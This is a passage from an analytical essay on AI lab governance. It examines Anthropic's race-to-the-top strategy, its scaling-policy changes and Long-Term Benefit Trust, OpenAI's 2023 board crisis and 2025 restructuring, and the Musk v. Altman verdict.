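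But δ can also be negative. When a lab known for its caution drops a promise, it gives everyone else an excuse to drop theirs. If this raised the rival's risk by three points in this example, the lab would make the world less safe even if the racing itself did no harm.

Amodei admits that δ and r tend to rise together. He writes that a lab has more influence on others when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and that the company has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission. He does not estimate how much Anthropic has sped up the field.

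Anthropic has not entirely given up the older argument either. In the same essay Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is the counterweight argument with a state as the rival. Anthropic has also made a version of the argument to investors. In a pitch that TechCrunch obtained in 2023, it sought money for a model ten times as capable as any then available, and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

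### Claude in 2022, and the promise that may not have been one

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022. It decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because a release might have set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

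Anthropic's delay in releasing a chatbot is the best evidence that its founders meant what they had said about racing. The first company to release a good chatbot gained a hundred million users within months, and Anthropic gave up its chance to be that company. However, the delay made little difference to the race. It lasted only until a competitor released something similar, and no competitor followed Anthropic's example.

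In *Core Views*, Anthropic also wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Many people in the AI safety community understood the company to have gone further and promised to stay slightly behind the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, wrote that Amodei had told him Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

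In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on most standard tests. People who had relied on Anthropic's supposed promise not to advance the frontier felt misled. Its defenders replied that it had never publicly made such a promise, which seems to be true. Still, the company benefited when donors, investors and recruits believed it had. Their belief was reasonable, because a lab one step behind could do nearly all the safety research that Anthropic's argument called for. By 2026 Amodei based his case on the opposite idea, that leading gives Anthropic more influence.

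### The promise to pause

Anthropic's most important public commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need much stronger protection against theft and misuse. If its models advanced faster than its protections, Anthropic would pause training until the protections caught up.

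OpenAI's Charter had promised help to another careful project that came close to AGI, and left the details until then. Anthropic set its own conditions in advance, and they did not depend on what any rival did. In the terms of the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, Anthropic had agreed to cooperate alone if necessary. (Amanda Askell, the paper's first author, later joined the company.)

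In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the policy's third level, so it put the stronger protections in place and released the model without a pause. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security requirement to exclude theft by certain insiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. It reasoned that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful research. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy requires regular public reports on risk. It also provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic thus promised restraint only if it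 judged itself to be ahead, whereas OpenAI's Charter had promised restraint if OpenAI was behind.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen their commitments. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that from the beginning the policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety".

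Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is somewhat persuasive, since a pause by one lab of several might change very little. But the same reasoning applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite already having larger competitors. A defender can say that Anthropic had hoped other labs would make the same promise or governments would require it, and changed course when neither happened. That is an honest reason for changing the policy, but it also implies that the race to the top had failed on the practice that mattered most.

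### What rivals copied

Other companies did adopt some of Anthropic's practices, or at least adopted similar ones soon afterwards.

| Practice | Anthropic | Other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds for dangerous capabilities | September 2023 | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 |
| Promise to halt if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 to February 2026 | OpenAI adopted a version in 2023, and in 2025 allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them |
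| Finding readable concepts inside a large commercial model | May 2024 | OpenAI in June 2024; Google DeepMind published tools for similar work in July |
| Refusing Pentagon use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | 2026 | Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted broader terms |

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies also promised to publish thresholds of this kind, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. On paper, even the promise to halt development became common across the industry for a while.

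Anthropic can't take all the credit, because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had worked on the idea of scaling policies before Anthropic published one, and the British government had asked the leading labs for them before its 2023 summit. OpenAI might have written its framework without Anthropic. The dates fit Amodei's account, but they would fit about as well if all the labs had been responding to METR and the British government.

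The practices that spread were also the cheap ones, since a company can publish a framework or repeat a research method without losing customers. Turning down a military contract costs money, and Anthropic's main rivals did not follow its example there. Anthropic's own record on military work is also mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists it among the companies that once banned military applications and then sought defence partnerships. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, commented "Boy oh boy has that changed" in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

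Some results in the same index support Amodei. OpenAI had taken the lead in risk assessment with a broader set of tests and a wider range of outside testers, and Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth. A race to the top should lead labs to outdo each other on safety in this way. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Anthropic influences other labs through researchers, customers and journalists who care about safety. That influence is likely to be weakest on the companies that worry least about those people, which are also the companies Anthropic gives as its reason for competing.

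The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its grades are not neutral. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. Mistral also said it sees a risk in a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Even if the argument for competing was sound in 2021, it stays sound only if Anthropic remains careful. A public benefit corporation's duty to its mission offers limited help, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it. The founders' main safeguard against the company becoming less careful is the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

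When Anthropic closed a funding round in May 2023, it created Class T stock, which only its Long-Term Benefit Trust may hold. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the stock lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors, and that their share would grow to a majority as the company reached time and funding milestones. Since the trustees have no money at stake, they can in theory choose directors who would turn down a profitable but dangerous plan.

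The Trust gained its power gradually. It appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. Zinner reports that it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. That month it appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the fourth seat. Anthropic praised him for bringing more than 35 new medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry.

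Kreps resigned in May. The Trust had still not replaced him in early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Dario and Daniela Amodei. So the Trust had in practice lost its board majority within about a month of gaining it, and for the rest of the summer Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break any tie.

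Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four built a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the expertise trustees should have. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was one of the original trustees but left in 2024. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

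Trustees serve one-year terms and can stay indefinitely. They choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board that includes the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Management therefore learns of the trustees' choice before they make it, though the notice requirement does not give it a veto. Anthropic's founders also helped choose the first trustees. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that this could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

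The trustees cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model. The company's share filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic has to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently powerful model, and they can then try to act through the directors they appointed. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, which is a strong power but a slow one to use when a release may be days away.

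### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and gave stockholders a way to end it if it went wrong. A large enough supermajority could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic did not publish the exact thresholds, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that without them outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no supermajority override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

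The override has a sensible purpose, because without it, trustees who choose their own successors could run the company badly indefinitely. But it also undermines the Trust when it matters most, because investors who would seldom assemble a supermajority over a routine appointment might do so if directors appointed by the trustees were about to give up tens of billions of dollars. An academic comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) covered in June, still found Anthropic's structure preferable, but concluded that neither company had removed the basic conflict between mission and money.

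After Anthropic's listing in November, outside investors could no longer vote to abolish the Trust. The founders' company now holds its narrow majority of the general vote through a single special share. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest business partners, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, in shares that carry a claim on profits but no general vote.

Anthropic has given its staff a class of stock that votes on a few specified matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who care only about profit, but offers much less protection from the founders. If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was taking too much risk and told their directors to remove him, the people most likely to object would be his co-founders and staff, whose shares would lose value. When OpenAI's board fired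 Altman in 2023, a revolt by employees helped to bring him back within days, and Anthropic's founders and employees would also have a formal vote.

The founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Until then, its votes follow the public vote whenever most of the founders cannot agree. After it lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, which makes a quick takeover difficult. The Trust's stock never expires, so the Trust's power should grow as the founders leave. Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four board seats requires an additional approval, so for now the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats by itself.

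Anthropic's supplier contracts also create pressure to move fast, even if no trustee or voting shareholder demands it. About $70.7 billion of its spending commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The listing and a private share sale brought in about $117 billion, so Anthropic could pause for some months and still pay its bills. It could not pause for long, because most of the $900 billion in commitments falls due later and the company needs rapid growth to cover it.

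### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published an open letter against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good".

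The signatories disagree about much else in AI. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon leads a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal also signed, as did the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on incomplete contracts. A few signatories have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. But much of the list consists of mathematicians, philosophers and safety researchers without such reasons.

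The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accompanied the letter. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the centre's first charge is that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz, who is generally friendlier to the company, drew the same conclusion from the share filing. He reads the filing as showing that self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it.

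This is the hardest charge to answer. Two months earlier, Amodei had written that self-improvement could outrun people's ability to control AI and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Securities law may explain part of the contrast, because it requires a company to tell investors how it could fail, including by falling behind. Amodei's substantive reply, in his November essay, is to call for a legal limit on the speed of self-improvement that binds every company. By then Anthropic had also postponed its next large training run. A company can compete under the present rules and ask for stricter ones without contradicting itself, but until the rules change, Anthropic is adding to the danger it describes.

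On the second charge, Anthropic did remove its promise to pause, but calling the removal quiet is unfair, since the company published the new policy and Kaplan gave TIME an interview about it. Anthropic replies that if it had paused alone, less careful labs would have taken the lead.

The centre's remaining charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. In 2024 the company asked California's legislators to remove parts of SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, including the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they amended it, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies. Anthropic's record is better than that of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed SB 1047 outright, but its changes did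 weaken that bill. Amodei has also faced the opposite accusation, that he exaggerates the dangers of AI so that regulation will protect his company from smaller competitors. The statement's phrase "self-serving regulation" covers both complaints.

Other critics have doubted that outsiders can see what Anthropic is really like. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the company for severance agreements that barred former employees from disparaging it or revealing that the agreements existed. Anthropic backed away from them in 2024, after similar agreements at OpenAI caused a scandal. The race to the top relies on researchers comparing labs and choosing the more careful one, so secrecy about why people leave undermines it.

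Some people now leave publicly, such as Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he thought both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. If candidates' praise for Anthropic puts pressure on its rivals, as Amodei says in his account of hiring, then a resignation like Coxon's should put pressure on Anthropic.

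The statement's last charge, that Anthropic seeks power for the greater good, applies to nearly every founder who has used the counterweight argument. In a comment quoted by Constantin, Hendrycks warned about any company that has persuaded itself that its dominance will benefit everyone. Amodei answers that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would make that judgement itself, under directors whom the Trust and the founders choose, while it still had hundreds of billions of dollars in compute orders to pay for.

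## 2023 to 2026: what non-profit control of OpenAI proved to be worth

On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive against the wishes of the company's staff. They had the legal power to dismiss him and used it, but he was back in charge within five days. Anthropic's trustees have not yet had to test whether they could remove their company's chief executive against similar opposition.

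### The dismissal

The non-profit controlled the capped-profit company that employed OpenAI's researchers and sold ChatGPT. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company, but no investor sat on the non-profit's board or could vote on who ran the business. The directors owed their duty to the mission, so they could dismiss a successful chief executive even if investors lost money.

The board had six members, of whom Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors, including Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, had left earlier that year and had not been replaced, so four votes made a majority. Sutskever joined the three outsiders in voting to dismiss Altman and remove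 Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day.

The directors announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples, even to the staff.

Toner told an interviewer in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. In October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved.

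After the crisis, the new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the previous directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

Trust and safety were harder to separate under OpenAI's structure than that conclusion suggests. The outside directors worked part-time and learned about the company's models mostly from its managers. If they couldn't believe the chief executive, they couldn't judge whether a release was safe, even if they had no complaint about any particular release.

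Toner and McCauley explained their decision to the jury in 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The lawyers also brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the payments firm Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. OpenAI's 2019 rules on conflicts of interest concentrated on directors' stakes in OpenAI itself.

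### Why the board lost

The directors controlled OpenAI, but almost all of its value lay in staff who could leave. On the night of 19 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. By the next day most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

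Microsoft could make this offer because it already had most of what a relocated lab would need, including a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers that ran it. The directors could have kept OpenAI's name, contracts and code while the people who understood the code rebuilt it at a company that no charity controlled.

The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would fall through if the company collapsed. OpenAI's limit on financial stakes covered its directors but not its employees, whom the board needed to keep the company running.

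Money was probably not the only reason people signed. Many employees admired Altman and thought the directors had behaved recklessly, and the directors gave them no reason to think otherwise. A board that had prepared its evidence and chosen a successor the staff respected might have kept enough of them. The board named Murati interim chief executive, but she sided with Altman, and within three days it replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear.

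According to Sutskever's deposition, the directors also talked with Anthropic that weekend about a merger that would have put Dario Amodei in charge of both labs. Sutskever opposed the merger, and it did not happen. He recalled that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible under the Charter, in which OpenAI had said it might stop competing and help another careful lab, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees were unwilling to accept it.

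Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Murray and Andhov conclude that "commercial interests prevailed". That fairly describes the result, though it leaves out how badly the board handled its case.

Competition between labs greatly weakened the board's position. If no other company had wanted OpenAI's researchers, they could have protested but would have had nowhere to take the project. By 2023, rich rivals of the kind the founders had cited to justify starting OpenAI gave its staff an easy way to escape the charity's control.

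### The plan to end non-profit control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would run the business. The non-profit would receive shares at a price based on independent financial advice, hire its own staff, and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

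OpenAI explained that investors willing to supply the sums it needed wanted conventional shares. In 2025, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but half of the money depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap on returns.

In February 2025 Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the bid unanimously, and Altman treated it as an attempt to slow down a competitor. But the non-profit had to get fair value, so a public offer of that size made a much lower valuation difficult to defend.

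Former employees objected for a different reason. In April, twelve of them asked the court hearing Musk's case to let them file a brief in his support. They argued that the non-profit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them. Several also signed the first open letter from Not For Private Gain, along with law professors and AI researchers. The signatories warned that the public would lose the cap on profits, the non-profit's claim to AGI itself, and directors whose main legal duty was to humanity. They thought no amount of money could compensate the non-profit for these losses, because its purpose was to ensure that AGI was safe and widely beneficial, and control over the leading lab served that purpose better than cash could.

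A separate coalition of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May, the company replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the most disputed part of its plan, announcing that the non-profit would stay in control. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Jennings had begun her review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan, and later hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal.

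The attorneys general achieved in a few months what the 2023 board could not do in five days. Employees and investors could defeat the board by leaving, but they had no similar threat against officials who could challenge the transaction they wanted. The attorneys general still had to bargain, because refusing everything might have cost the charity much of its company's value.

### The terms of October 2025

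OpenAI completed the new arrangement on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC and Microsoft received 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI had announced in September that the non-profit's stake would exceed $100 billion, and at closing it valued the stake at about $130 billion.

Jennings and Bonta each conditionally agreed not to object. California wrote its conditions into a signed contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), whose main terms follow.

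| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | State |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Both |
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the Foundation | Both |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money | Both |
| Releases | The Foundation's safety committee can demand changes or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Both |
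| Committee chair | The chair stays off the company's board but may observe all its meetings | Both |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, stay off the company's board | Both |
| Major changes | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more of the stock that carries the Foundation's control | California |
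| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the research, products and staff it reasonably needs, free of charge | California; Delaware also required access |
| Notice | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, a weakening of its rights, or a move out of California | California; Delaware gets notice of major governance changes |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter | California |

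The law normally requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance competing interests, but the rule on safety decisions removes that balancing. Someone still has to decide which questions concern safety. A launch date can affect both testing time and revenue, and directors who call it a commercial matter can weigh the competing interests again.

The power to stop a release may prove more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the old board used. A dismissal turns a disagreement into a fight over the whole company, whereas a committee can hold back one model for a month without threatening anyone's job. The committee could also act on evidence about the model rather than about a person's character.

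A bigger weakness is that the two boards have mostly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors at the time of the deal, including Altman. All of them also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. Because the Foundation chooses the company's directors, seven people had at first appointed themselves. Even with a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board, six of the eight would still owe duties to both organisations. California requires people who serve on both boards to take annual training in telling those duties apart, and the company's own compliance chief helps to provide it.

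Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The 2023 dismissal was at least an attempt to do so, but its failure supports his doubts. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, a reprinted CalMatters report, cites experts and advocates who saw many ways the company could end up in charge. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also questions how well the safeguards will work and whether the price was fair.

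The Foundation can also surrender its control. Its rights last only as long as it holds a special class of stock, Class N, and its own board decides whether to keep that stock. California would get notice of a change of control but no automatic veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court, a right the agreement reserves. Jennings, who is elected in a state of about a million people, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware's charities, and her office notes that in OpenAI's case this means "all of humanity".

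Both states also brought the 2018 Charter into the agreement. According to Delaware's summary, the company commits to using the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, and California requires the company to publish the Charter. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival therefore gained some official support in 2025, which makes it awkward that Altman left the promise out of his new principles a few months later.

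The non-profit gave up an important power in the separate agreement with Microsoft. Previously, its board decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI, so the board could in principle have declared a system to be AGI and withheld it from OpenAI's largest commercial partner. An independent panel must now verify any such declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products run until 2032 and include systems built after AGI, while its rights to research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever is earlier. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

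### What happened to the charity's financial claim

If C is the most that investors and employees could collect under the old caps and V is the total value the company eventually produces, the non-profit's old claim was worth V − C, or nothing if V was less than C. The new claim is simply 0.26V. The old one is larger when

V − C > 0.26V, which means V > C/0.74.

OpenAI never published C. In January 2023 *Fortune* reported limits of about $92 billion in profit for Microsoft and $150 billion for other investors and employees, and OpenAI later raised more money. If C were $300 billion, for example, the two claims would be equal when the company was worth about $405 billion.

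| Value of OpenAI | Old claim, with C at $300 billion | New claim, at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $500 billion, about the value at the recapitalisation | $200 billion | $130 billion |
| $852 billion, the value in spring 2026 | $552 billion | $222 billion |
| $1.25 trillion, the value in November 2026 | $950 billion | $325 billion |

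The last valuation, $1.25 trillion, was reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). On these figures, the charity exchanged a claim on most of the value of a very successful OpenAI for about a quarter of it. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this case in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, arguing that the non-profit had held most of the profit interests. He compares the result to talking a mugger down from all of your money to half of it.

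Uncertainty about OpenAI's future value makes the old claim look even better. Suppose OpenAI is equally likely to end up worth $105 billion or $705 billion, for an average of $405 billion. The new claim is then worth $105 billion on average. The old one pays nothing in the bad case and $405 billion in the good case, an average of just over $200 billion. Because the old claim gave the charity everything above a limit, the charity had the most to gain if OpenAI was extremely successful, which is also when society might most need someone to share out the proceeds.

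But the comparison assumes that the recapitalisation changed neither V nor C. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. If investors would have put less money into the old company, V would have been smaller under the old structure. With C at $300 billion, 26% of a company worth $1.25 trillion is worth more to the charity than the old claim on any company worth less than $625 billion.

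More investment would also have raised C. If OpenAI had kept its caps and raised another $100 billion with returns capped at ten times the investment, C would have grown by $1 trillion, and the charity's old claim on a $1.25 trillion company would have been worth nothing. With a cap of twice the investment, the claim would have been worth $750 billion. OpenAI reportedly also planned to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled them in about four years.

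The new claim also pays sooner. A residual claim might have paid nothing for decades, while the Foundation can sell or borrow against ordinary shares. It has begun by committing $25 billion to health research and to "AI resilience", meaning practical protection against AI's risks. OpenAI described this as a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". A market valuation is a present estimate of uncertain future profits, so the table's figures for the old claim aren't sums the charity could have spent.

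New share issues will shrink the Foundation's 26%. Brockman told the jury in May 2026 that its stake was worth as much as $200 billion, which would be about 23% of an $852 billion company. But the Foundation also has a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later, which gives it "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not said how much. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise from the 2025 price would make the company worth $5 trillion. The old claim would then be worth $4.7 trillion and the 26% stake $1.3 trillion, so the Foundation would need another 68% of the company from the warrant to make up the difference.

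The deal was therefore probably bad for the charity if OpenAI could have raised the same money with low caps, and may have been good if it could not. SoftBank's conditions show that at least one very large investor wanted the caps removed, but not what investors would have accepted if the board had refused.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk asked a court to undo the whole arrangement. He had sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in August 2024, after dropping an earlier suit, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money only for the purpose he gave it for, and that the defendants had breached that duty and enriched themselves.

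OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, which allows a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She refused on 15 January 2026. Her opinion cited a journal that Brockman kept during the 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company, according to Local News Matters.

In August of that year Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" He also wrote that he couldn't see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He thought Musk would correctly say that his co-founders had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes another entry, in which Brockman called it "morally bankrupt" to start such a company and cut Musk out.

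In court, Brockman acknowledged that he had paid nothing for his OpenAI stake, then worth close to $30 billion. He said a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given the other $29 billion to the non-profit, and Brockman said he had not.

The journal is good evidence of mixed motives, which Brockman and Sutskever had already partly admitted to Musk in September 2017. It doesn't prove that anyone broke a trust, because people can write down a tempting option without taking it. The passages about honesty are more damaging than the one about money, because they concern what Musk had been led to believe. Even those passages fit OpenAI's account in one respect, since Brockman worried about creating a for-profit *without* Musk, who had wanted one himself. Under one proposal, Musk would have had a bare majority of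 the shares and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each.

Molo summed up his case as "You can't steal a charity." He said the non-profit's remaining stake was no defence, and compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. He also told jurors that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and mostly gave grants instead of doing AI research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

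OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his $38 million and that nobody had promised OpenAI would stay a non-profit forever. They said he had joined talks about a for-profit, stopped giving when he could not control it, and sued only after starting a competitor. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI co-founder under fire in court over $30bn stake* (2026) reports Brockman's argument that OpenAI had created the best-resourced non-profit in history, with "over $150 billion worth of equity value".

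Brockman judged the charity by its money, and by that measure it had succeeded far beyond what its donors could have expected, while Molo's museum comparison was about its work. OpenAI's founders had set up the charity to develop AI, and a company with other shareholders now did that. Whether this still served the charitable purpose depended on how much weight to give the company's identical mission and the Foundation's power to enforce it.

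Both sides in the case invoked the race. Musk presented his donation as a way to counterbalance Google, while OpenAI's lawyers argued that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). The founders had originally used the same rivalry to justify creating the charity, which the restructuring left with a quarter of the shares.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified as an expert for Musk, said the possible rewards of AGI encourage companies to put safety second. He said that until someone solves the scientific problem of making AI safe, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". He agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla were developing AGI.

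### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. This was the first question on the verdict form, and they answered no others. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

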